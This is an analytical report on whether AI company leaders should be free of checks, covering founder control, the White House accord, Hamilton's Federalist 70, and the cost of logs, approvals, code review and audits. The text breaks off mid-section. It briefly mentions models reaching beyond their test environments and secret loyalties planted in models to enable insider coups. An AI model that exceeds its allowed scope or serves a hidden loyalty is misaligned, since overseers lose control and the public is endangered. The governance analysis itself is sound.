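# The race argument for leaving AI company leaders unconstrained, and the replies to it

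## Who can check the leader of an AI company today

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The American ones include Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A chief executive, a controlling founder or a small top group directs each company. The race argument is that competition with rival companies or with China requires leaders whom no board, auditor or internal control can slow or overrule. Opponents reply that checks slow companies only a little, that the important checks restrict misuse of the models (an insider using them to gain illegitimate power or break the law), not how the leader runs the company, and that checks matter most when the stakes are highest.

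In this dispute, a check is any person or body that can see, delay, refuse or reverse what a leader does, or any rule that provides for this. Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction between kinds of check.

A check on use limits what a leader may do with the company's own models. One example is a log that records every request to the company's strongest model, including the chief executive's, and that the chief executive cannot erase. Another is multi-party approval, which requires a second person's consent before anyone can access a guardrail-free model (a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests).

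A board has a check on the company's strategy if it can stop a training run, block a release, or dismiss the chief executive.

Requiring a second signature delays one person's request, perhaps for an hour, while stopping a training run can delay the whole company. Someone could therefore accept the race argument against checks on strategy but reject it against checks on use. The distinction is not always clear, because researchers who work with guardrail-free models all day would find that an approval rule slows their research. Checks on use also depend on checks on strategy, because a leader whom nobody can overrule can tell the staff to switch off the log. So the question of who can overrule or remove a leader comes first, even for someone who worries only about misuse.

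### Founder control at Meta, Google and SpaceX

In an ordinary American corporation, according to Anthropic's 2023 account of its own structure, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, stockholders elect the directors and may remove or sue them, and the board selects and oversees the chief executive. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can escape this check, because he can hold a majority of the votes with a minority of the shares and then pick the directors whose job is to oversee him.

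The arrangement is common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Whitehead, a policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, writes in the opinion article *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta pioneered the model. She gives no vote counts for either company, though The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* also lists Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting rights at Meta. Zuckerberg is both Meta's founder and its chief executive. Meta's directors can refuse him, but they know he can replace them at the next vote.

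Google is slightly different because its controlling founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company. They can choose a board that would dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but nobody has that power over them.

SpaceX has gone furthest of the three. Just after the company published its prospectus for a stock-market listing, Whitehead reported that Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones, which gives Musk a clear majority. SpaceX also planned to go without an independent board or compensation committee, as American rules allow for a "controlled company". Whitehead also reported that Musk moved SpaceX to Texas, whose business court is friendly to directors, after a Delaware court voided his pay package at Tesla over weak board independence (a higher court later overturned that ruling). The choice of court matters because a lawsuit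 is one of the few checks that a majority of votes does not defeat. She also described a new Nasdaq rule that lets very large newcomers into the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Index funds must then buy the shares almost at once, and active fund managers lose much of their leverage to demand changes.

### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI's formal arrangement looks much stricter. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the for-profit company and can legally appoint and remove the company's directors. It could remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, through them.

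According to Whitehead, the difficulty is that largely the same people sit on both boards, and many of them joined after Altman's return in November 2023, when an earlier board had dismissed him and taken him back within five days. She infers from this that operational power lies increasingly with the chief executive. Her conclusion goes a little beyond the facts she cites, because directors who owe their seats to a crisis that Altman won need not defer to him. But the overlap does mean that if the company's board approves a risky release, most of the people at the Foundation who could overrule it have already voted for it.

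OpenAI's structure may also change. The company filed confidential paperwork to go public in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its present structure rests on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. A critic whom Fortune (2026) interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for new terms should the structure lower its valuation.

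### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with two separate groups choosing its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before a listing, describes both powers but does not give seat numbers. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus as giving four seats to the trust and three to the founders' vote. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and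 the company warned them that they cannot change its outcome.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the votes of the founders' share, Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority of them agrees, Lichtenberg reports, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three other founders to win a vote, while Musk and Zuckerberg can each win one alone at their own companies. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

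Can the trust remove Amodei? Not directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains: it can only choose directors, and those directors could dismiss him. Nor can trustees stop a training run. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic expressly denies them any authority over daily management or the setting of strategy. The trust is a check on strategy at one remove, and a slow one. That seems to be by design. When investors and clients asked in late 2023 whether Anthropic's board could suddenly sack its chief executive too, the company's general counsel told them that it could not happen there, Time reported. (The trust elected only one director in five in those days.)

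The trust's independence depends on who picks the trustees and who can overrule them. Sitting trustees notify the board's nominating committee, then choose new trustees by majority vote for renewable one-year terms. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic used the controlled-company exemption to put her there. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives management a chance to comment before the trustees choose.

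It is harder to tell who can overrule the trust, partly because the terms have changed. Under the 2023 rules, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and Whitehead took this to mean that the founders and their main backers, Amazon and Google, kept ultimate authority. Since the listing, that reading looks out of date for the backers. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. The reading may still hold for the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a class of share that votes only on certain limited matters, which is presumably how they could help overrule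 it. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks to him like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety.

Even on his reading, Anthropic differs from Meta and SpaceX because people who own no shares in the company choose most of its directors, and no one can override them alone.

All these arrangements, from Musk's extra votes to Anthropic's trust, concern strategy and determine who could dismiss a leader. A director would not learn from any of them that the leader had spent the weekend using a model without guardrails for his own purposes.

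### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a common set of checks across the five companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI). Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk signed for their companies, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. The text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

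1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, whether a model pursues what its developers want) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The companies agreed to announce a process for this by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.
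2. **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes whatever problems turn up. The companies are to form it by 31 December 2026.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work. The companies are to hire one by 31 December 2026.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company remedies what they find. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

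Trump called the Accord morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirement. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The Accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can hire its own evaluator. Some states have gone further. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes a wave of state laws in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). These laws require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits.

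The Accord covers how models behave but not what a company's leader does with them. Companies promise to monitor "their models" and to keep them out of systems where they do not belong. The opening lines, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), give the aim as ensuring that the companies' "technology behaves as intended". Earlier incidents explain this focus on model behavior. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

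But "as intended" does not specify whose intention counts. If a chief executive tells a guardrail-free model to break into a rival's network and it does so, the technology has behaved as the executive intended. The four layers require no logs of what senior staff ask of the models and no multi-party approval, and they set no limit on who may use a guardrail-free version. Little in the text addresses the danger of AI-enabled coups, in which a few people use AI to seize power.

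Safeguards built for other purposes might also catch misconduct by insiders. A company that monitors deployed models for cyberattacks might detect an insider's attack too. An auditor who tests alignment might find a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve one person's interests, because it is also a fault in the model. These discoveries would depend on the monitoring covering the models that insiders use.

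The Accord is also a weak check on strategy. The board committee must ensure that the company remedies problems, and a determined committee could treat this as grounds for holding back a release, but the text does not spell out such a power. The committee can also be only as independent as the board it comes from. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official. At SpaceX, Musk's votes decide who the directors are. In its listing plans the company claimed an exemption from having an independent board, but it will still have to find independent members for this committee.

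### The two races

The race argument draws on two competitions. The first is between companies, for customers, revenue and the best model. Anthropic's general counsel told Time in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, and that more time for testing gives researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. These goals conflict because testing delays the launch. The pressure has grown since. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also notes that the company does not intend to slow development unilaterally.

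The second competition is between the United States and China. Trump announced a federal task force in October, and Crowell & Moring quote its stated purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A lead here means the amount of time by which one side is ahead of the next in AI capability.

The same check can matter a lot in one race and hardly at all in the other. If a board delays one company's model by a month, that company may lose its place to an American rival, but the American lead over China hardly changes if the rival is about as far along. A rule that delays all five companies by a month leaves their order roughly as it was but shortens the American lead over China by a month.

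## The case for unconstrained leaders in a race

Nobody in the AI industry seems to have published the race argument whole. Leaders have defended single steps of it, usually while arguing about something else, such as regulation or a pay package. Joined together and put at their strongest, the steps are:

1. The race, against rival companies or against China, is real, and close enough that a modest delay could change who leads.
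2. It matters greatly who wins.
3. Speed decides who wins.
4. Checks on leaders cost speed.
5. If a good company slows down and a worse rival does not, the worse rival wins.
6. So the leader of a good company should be free of checks that could slow or overrule them.

The wording is a reconstruction, and so is the claim that the steps belong together.

Someone who accepts the premises about the race has good reason not to slow the company, but can still support constraints on its leader. A government rule that makes every company wait 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it would slow the company, but leave its chief executive as powerful inside it as before. If the company instead logged all of the chief executive's requests to its strongest model, that would constrain the chief executive without delaying the next model.

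The premise that checks slow a company down is plainly true of some checks but doubtful of others, so it does not close this gap. If only some checks are slow, a company can drop those and keep the rest. To justify freeing a leader from checks in general, the argument also needs what this report calls the freedom premise, that the leader's freedom is what makes the company fast.

The strongest version of the freedom premise concerns how oversight affects a leader's decisions, rather than the time spent waiting for signatures. A leader who knows that somebody can overrule them may ask for consent too early and avoid bets that are hard to explain to a committee. A veto could therefore slow a company even if nobody ever used it. But leaders' public statements support the premises about the race much better than they support this one.

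### A race measured in months

Meta's chief executive gives the fullest statement of the premises about the race in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026 (Zuckerberg, 2026). Zuckerberg argues that companies should put "superintelligence" (AI beyond human capacity) in everyone's hands and not leave it with a few institutions. In a passage on American leadership, he writes that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history. He says rivals copy innovations within months, but people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable".

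Quick copying is a problem for the race argument, though. If rivals catch up within months, then a company that falls a month behind can catch up too. It loses some sales, but that matters much less to the world than to the company. A short delay matters as much as the argument requires only if something makes a small lead permanent.

Zuckerberg describes one way a short lead might become permanent. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, a company that doesn't let its system direct a lot of computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. Such a system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. If so, a two-month lead could decide the race permanently. He gives no evidence that the gains would be so large (his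 own words are "theoretically" and "conceivably"), and he does not conclude that Meta should get there first regardless of the consequences. He wants people to direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals, so that no one and no AI system gains such an advantage.

Zuckerberg is firmer about the stakes, arguing that the countries that lead in AI will shape how far democratic values, prosperity and security spread. He says falling behind would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting problem for national security than any specific issue that comes up during development. The columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected to this ranking in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026). He wrote that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that nobody can fix by trying again, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection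 matters because the race argument holds only if winning is more important than avoiding the harms that checks would have prevented.

The essay's most useful line for the race argument is Zuckerberg's claim that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He is discussing government policy, including how fast the country can build power stations and data centers, whether it slows its own AI companies, and whether export controls slow foreign ones. He doesn't discuss there who may overrule a chief executive, so anyone who quotes the line as a defense of unchecked leaders is misusing it. He also qualifies the claim by saying that American companies may sometimes extend their lead by more than a few months, and that taking more time over new risks may then produce safer solutions.

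A month later, Zuckerberg gave an example that fits the qualification better than the warning. Amodei had called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Zuckerberg answered that each company could slow down by itself when safety required it. He said Meta had held back its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its rivals to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). A defender of the race argument can cite this example, since a leader whom shareholders cannot outvote still chose caution. But Meta also gave up more time than the two months Zuckerberg calls incredibly valuable, and he thinks that was clearly right.

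He added that companies have their own reasons to be careful, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. Both incentives concern products, so they give a leader little reason to hold back from using the models in ways customers never see.

The remaining premise, that a worse rival wins if a good company slows down, requires someone to judge which company is the good one. For Zuckerberg it is Meta, which builds AI for individuals while most other labs build it for companies, governments and other institutions. If those labs lead, he writes, the institutions will gain power at individuals' expense. In 2016, Musk saw Google as the worse rival. Any leader can call their own company the good one and a rival the worse one, and they cannot all be right. If every board accepted its own leader's judgment, the worst leader in the industry would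 be left unconstrained along with the best.

This difficulty mostly disappears in the race with China, because someone who prefers an American lead does not have to rank the American companies. But a delay at one company hardly changes that lead, which weakens the case for leaving any one company's leader unconstrained.

### Energy in the executive

The claim that a company moves faster under a person nobody can overrule resembles Alexander Hamilton's classic argument about governments. In *Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, he defended the single president of the proposed American constitution against people who wanted several executives, or a council to share the power. He wrote that decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch mark the work of one man far more than that of any greater number, and he thought this energy essential to protecting the community against foreign attack. His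 view that a badly executed government is bad in practice, whatever it may be in theory, also suits the race argument well.

Hamilton was not writing about companies, but his reasons carry over to some extent.

A leader who needs nobody's consent can make decisions quickly. If a rival releases a much better coding model, such a leader can move half the company's chips to a new training run that afternoon. A leader who shares power with a committee has to call a meeting, explain the plan to people who know less about it, and perhaps trade something for their votes. Hamilton thought disagreement was useful in a legislature, where delay can stop a bad law, but harmful in an executive, where it weakens action just when the country needs it. He also expected it to turn personal. The Bill of Rights Institute's teaching edition of *Federalist No. 70* quotes his warning that "bitter dissensions"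 spring up among people who share an office and weaken their authority.

These arguments count against running a company by committee, but they are much weaker against a board that stays out of daily decisions and can dismiss the chief executive if those decisions turn out badly.

A company can also lose a race by giving up too early, which an unconstrained leader is better able to avoid. According to Fortune (2021), founder share structures protect management's ability to make long-term moves whose short-term consequences shareholders may dislike. As Meta spent heavily on AI, for example, its capital expenditure rose from $17.01 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports. Over the same period, its free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $8.55 billion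 to $784 million. Meta planned to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion over the full year. Investors in an ordinary company might have demanded cuts, and a chief executive worried about the next vote might have made them, but Zuckerberg could ignore such demands without risking his job.

Large bets are probably the best support for the freedom premise, because a company that orders its data centers two years late cannot easily make up the lost time. But Meta's figures show only that Zuckerberg could stick with his bet, not that it was a good one. Meta was also still earning $15.8 billion a quarter, so he has not yet had to stick with it through losses. And a founder could be completely free from impatient shareholders and still accept a safety committee that can hold back a release, or a log of what he asks the models to do.

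Secrecy matters in an industry where rivals copy ideas within months. Everyone who approves a training run must learn something about it, and might then leak the design, take it to a competitor or attract a foreign spy. A leader who decides alone can keep a new method among the people building it. But hundreds of engineers may already know the method, so a handful of directors or auditors under a duty of confidence would add little to the risk. The race argument also supports keeping secrets only from rivals, not from the people whose job is to watch the leader.

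Hamilton's last reason was that when several people share power, each can blame the others for a failure, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. The same could happen at an AI company. If five committees approve a new model that then helps criminals shut down a hospital, an investigator may find that each committee relied on the other four. With one person in charge, everyone knows who is responsible. Hamilton also argued, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's summary, that people would watch a single executive "more narrowly" than a group.

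### What Hamilton asked for in return

The argument about blame works only if somebody can act on the blame. Hamilton knew this, and wrote that safety in a republic requires an executive who depends on the people and is responsible to them. He praised politicians who wanted a single executive alongside a numerous legislature, because he thought the legislature was better suited to deliberation and to protecting the people's interests. The constitution he was defending gave Congress the power to impeach the president and to declare war, and made the president stand for election every four years.

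Hamilton wanted one person to decide, which is different from wanting a person whom nobody can remove. Someone who follows him would reject two joint chief executives, or a committee that votes on every training run, but could accept a board that dismisses a chief executive who fails.

*Federalist 70* also discusses the British king, who answered to nobody. Hamilton thought a council made sense for the king because its members could at least answer to the nation for their advice, even though the king did not have to follow it. In a republic the president is himself accountable, so a council would only help him avoid responsibility. A chief executive whom the directors can dismiss is in the president's position. A founder with a majority of the votes, like Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX, is more like the king, and on Hamilton's reasoning such a founder needs a council more than other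 chief executives do.

A defender of founder control might answer that founders do face consequences. Customers can leave, engineers can resign, and prosecutors can charge a founder like anybody else. Hamilton counted public censure as a form of responsibility, and as the more important form for elected officials. But he was thinking of officials who could lose the next election because of it. A founder who controls the shareholder votes can keep the job despite the same criticism.

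### Zuckerberg on sole decision-makers

Zuckerberg accepts much of the race argument but rejects its conclusion. Near the end of his August essay, he calls independent oversight important because the stakes are high. He writes that neither he "or anyone else" should decide alone how companies deploy superintelligence, because that would not serve him, Meta or the world. He says Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He concedes that Meta is founder-controlled, adds that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, and encourages the other labs to set up something similar.

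This passage is best taken from Meta's own page. The artist Ben Grosser (2026) blacked out most of the essay as satire in *The Future is for Everyone Zuckerberg Redacted by Grosser*, removing "not" and "or anyone else" so that Zuckerberg appears to recommend himself as sole decision-maker. If that text is copied without its black bars, it looks like a damning quotation but means the opposite of what Zuckerberg wrote.

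The new arrangement is a check on Zuckerberg's strategy, since it concerns which models Meta releases. He writes that the directors will approve criteria and review releases, but he does not explicitly say that they can stop a release that fails the review. The arrangement does not cover training runs, or what he and his staff do with unreleased models. The directors also owe their seats to his votes. He could probably undo this limit on himself, but it is still more than the race argument requires of him.

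PPC Land noticed a tension between this commitment and the warning about delay. A board review adds a step between training and release, and Zuckerberg says in the same essay that losing one month could endanger the American lead. The two are compatible if the review is quick or starts before training ends. He proposes a similarly early start for the government. Companies would share checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) so that officials could prepare for new risks without delaying the release. He appears to object to delay rather than to oversight as such, and in September he called independent evaluators "industry best practice". He opposes slowing the company needlessly but does not conclude from this that its leader should be unconstrained.

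His broader philosophy supports the same conclusion. He writes that hoping an absolute power will be benevolent has not historically led to safe outcomes, and that everyone else does worse if a small number of individuals or businesses hold the power of superintelligence. He is criticizing rival labs that keep strong models to themselves, but his argument applies equally well to a founder.

### Musk's votes at Tesla

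Of the leaders discussed here, Musk has argued most openly for more control over a company, though that company was Tesla, which makes cars and is developing humanoid robots. In the autumn of 2025, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion in stock, which would also raise his share of the votes. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on how to vote, recommended against it. Fortune (2025) reported that on an earnings call that October, Musk called them "corporate terrorists" and said he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on their advice.

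Musk was worried about who would control a dangerous technology after he had built it. He didn't claim that Tesla would lose to a rival if shareholders could dismiss him. Someone could think he was the safest person to control a robot army without believing there was a race.

On the same call, Musk said he wanted enough votes to have real influence, but not so many that shareholders "can't" fire him "if I go insane", Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports. Hamilton could have agreed with that limit, but it leaves open who decides that a leader has gone insane. At a company with many small shareholders, investors rely partly on the advisers Musk had just insulted to make that judgment. Musk also doesn't hold to this limit at SpaceX, where nobody can fire him against his will.

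Tesla's shareholders approved the package on 6 November 2025, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favor. The vote shows most of them wanted to keep Musk on his terms. They may have feared he would leave, or expected to get rich if Musk met the package's targets, and neither reason requires believing that unchecked leaders win races.

One version of Musk's case comes close to the freedom premise. In January 2024 he posted on X that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes and would otherwise prefer to build AI and robotics products elsewhere. If a company depends on one exceptional person who will not work under a check, the check does slow the company, but the slowdown comes from that person's refusal. If every frontier company imposed the same check, such a leader would have nowhere better to go, except perhaps to found a new company.

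### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

The argument came closest to a real test in private at OpenAI, and the record became public only because Musk later sued the company. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but they could not agree on who should control it.

The race was against Google, which owned DeepMind, the AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Sciencing's *The Chilling Concern Elon Musk Had About Google's Deepmind AI* quotes a 2016 email in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world", and he feared what would happen if it was the first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the founders understood as AI better than humans).

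OpenAI says that Musk asked for a majority of the new company's equity, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. On 15 September 2017 he created a company for this purpose, and OpenAI later published its registration. Two days earlier, he had written in an email that he would unequivocally control the company at first, but that this would change quickly as the board grew to a dozen members or more.

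The strongest version of Musk's case was that a small non-profit could not keep up with Google, which had far more money and researchers, and that only someone with his wealth and reputation could build a serious competitor in time. After the talks over control failed, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. In an email that OpenAI has published, he wrote that Tesla offered the only chance of matching Google, and that even this chance was small. According to OpenAI, he said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

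The rivalry with Google explains why OpenAI needed money, but not why the person who brought it had to have control. As his co-founders recalled it to him, Musk said he wanted to be chief executive because everyone should know who was in charge. That reason is close to Hamilton's point about one answerable person and has little to do with speed.

Two of the co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, replied on 20 September 2017 in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would keep absolute control once the company made real progress, whatever he intended at the time. They had learned during the negotiation how much such control mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which both they and Musk feared Hassabis might create. They therefore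 thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could design another that ruled this out.

On this reply, the race is real but doesn't justify leaving leaders unconstrained. The founders wanted to beat Google because they feared that one person would control AGI, and giving one person control in order to win would have produced the outcome they were racing to prevent. The reply is strong when people are racing because they fear concentrated power. It is weaker when they fear China in particular, because someone might dislike an American founder with absolute power and still prefer him to the Chinese government.

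A defender of Musk could say that he had offered to dilute his control over time. But a leader can break a promise to give up power unless the company's documents force the transfer on a fixed date, and such documents would themselves be a check on the leader.

OpenAI published its side of this record while fighting Musk in court, so it may not be fully reliable. OpenAI says that the negotiations ended because the others refused him full control, and accuses him of quoting selectively from Brockman's private journal. The co-founders' email is better supported, because ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes it from the court case. The email also reads as balanced, because it questions Sam Altman, who still became chief executive. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that Brockman and Sutskever told him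 they had not been able to fully trust his judgments either, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

OpenAI says Musk told the others that they would fail without him. The company turned down a leader who wanted full control and still became one of the strongest AI companies in the world, which is some evidence against the freedom premise. But this is only one case, and nobody can know how the company would have done under Musk.

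He had also tried to reassure his co-founders by saying that their ability to leave was their greatest power. This was a real check on the leader of a small laboratory in 2017, who could build very little if the best researchers left. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed with him, writing that once the company was actually on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. Their argument gets stronger as AI systems take over more of the research, because a leader then needs fewer people to stay.

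## The reply that checks cost little speed

This reply disputes the premise that checks on leaders slow AI companies down. Its proponents can accept that the race is real and that a lost month could matter, because they think the disputed checks take far less than a month. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about who controls frontier AI, that surgeons sign consent forms, pilots sign pre-flight checklists and judges sign rulings, and they write that "None of them is slower for it."

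Taken literally, this is too strong, since a pre-flight check takes several minutes. But an airline loses those minutes only if the aircraft could otherwise have left, and the crew can often do the check while passengers are still boarding. The best version of the reply relies on the same point. A project's critical path is the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. A check that runs alongside a slower step takes money and staff time but doesn't slow the project, and the race argument is about speed. Reconstructed this way, the reply is that most checks are off the critical path and the rest are short or rare.

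### Logs and second approvals

Logging what people ask the company's models to do is the cheapest of these checks. The company pays for storage, for software that flags odd requests, and for people to review them. The reviewers read the requests afterwards, so nobody has to wait for them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar propose something similar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize power. Some AI research has both innocent and dangerous uses, and they suggest a company could allow it by default, log it, and later compare it with the official duties of whoever did it. Work doesn't have to wait for anyone to review the log, so logging causes no delay, but it also can't stop anything a leader finishes before somebody reads the log.

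Requiring a second person to approve access to a model without guardrails makes people wait, but most of them have other work to do in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff make 30 requests a week and each request waits an hour. If only one request in ten holds up any work, the 30 hours of waiting delay work by three hours a week.

Over a year this comes to 156 hours, or about 20 working days. Individual researchers lose those hours one at a time while hundreds of colleagues keep working, so the next model would come out 20 working days later only if every blocked hour fell on the critical path.

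A defender of the race argument could dispute these figures, since an hour's wait is realistic only when an approver is at their desk. A request made at 11 p.m. may wait until 9 a.m. If every request took ten hours and one in ten still blocked work, the lost time would rise to 30 hours a week. The company could avoid most of this delay by paying approvers to work in shifts.

The number of requests is a harder problem. Forethought notes that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further for some purpose) in their research, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules. If the approval rule covered every such model, researchers would constantly have to ask for permission.

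The report suggests stricter safeguards, such as sign-off from more people, for projects that use a lot of computing power, because these projects are more likely to create a powerful model without guardrails or a secret loyalty that others can't detect. Few approvals would be needed, since a company has only enough chips for a few large projects at once. The drawback is that small fine-tuning runs would only be logged.

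### Code review by two people

Forethought also recommends that several people review all the code used to develop a model, to make secret loyalties harder to insert. Many software companies already use a similar process, in which an engineer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the shared code. Unlike logging, this review has to finish before the code can be used, so it can easily delay the project.

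The most detailed evidence on how much it slows work comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers reached that goal in the tenth month.

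Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests at the company, which grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and humans still approved about half without a written comment.

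Some of the evidence supports the race argument. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This is only a correlation, since AI-authored changes may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

Other companies seem to have the same problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Faros AI, a software vendor, of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose 91%. The paper connects this to the management theorist Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints. According to that theory, speeding up one step does not raise total output if another step is the bottleneck.

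But the company that He and colleagues studied did double its output. They conclude that it kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, so they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure misses many defects. The pressure on reviewers mostly weakened review instead of slowing the company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, goes further and tells its AI agents that humans "must not" review code.

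Lighter review may be a reasonable trade if the aim is to catch ordinary bugs, but it is a worse one for catching an insider. Nobody reverses a change that plants a secret loyalty unless they notice it, so the flat rate of reversals doesn't measure this danger. A tired reviewer who approves changes without comment also does little to stop a chief executive. One recommendation from He and colleagues is that organizations decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A frontier AI company could do this by keeping two human reviewers for the code that trains and tests its models and letting software check the rest.

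### External audits and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An external audit requires fees and staff time to answer the auditor's questions. It delays the company's work only if the company has to wait for the result. A yearly audit of internal controls does not hold up any release, but an audit of each model before release does, unless the auditor starts early enough.

The companies that signed the White House Accord are only now hiring outside auditors, so there is no record yet of what those audits cost. The most comparable long record comes from accounting, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At companies above a certain size, an outside auditor must attest to that assessment.

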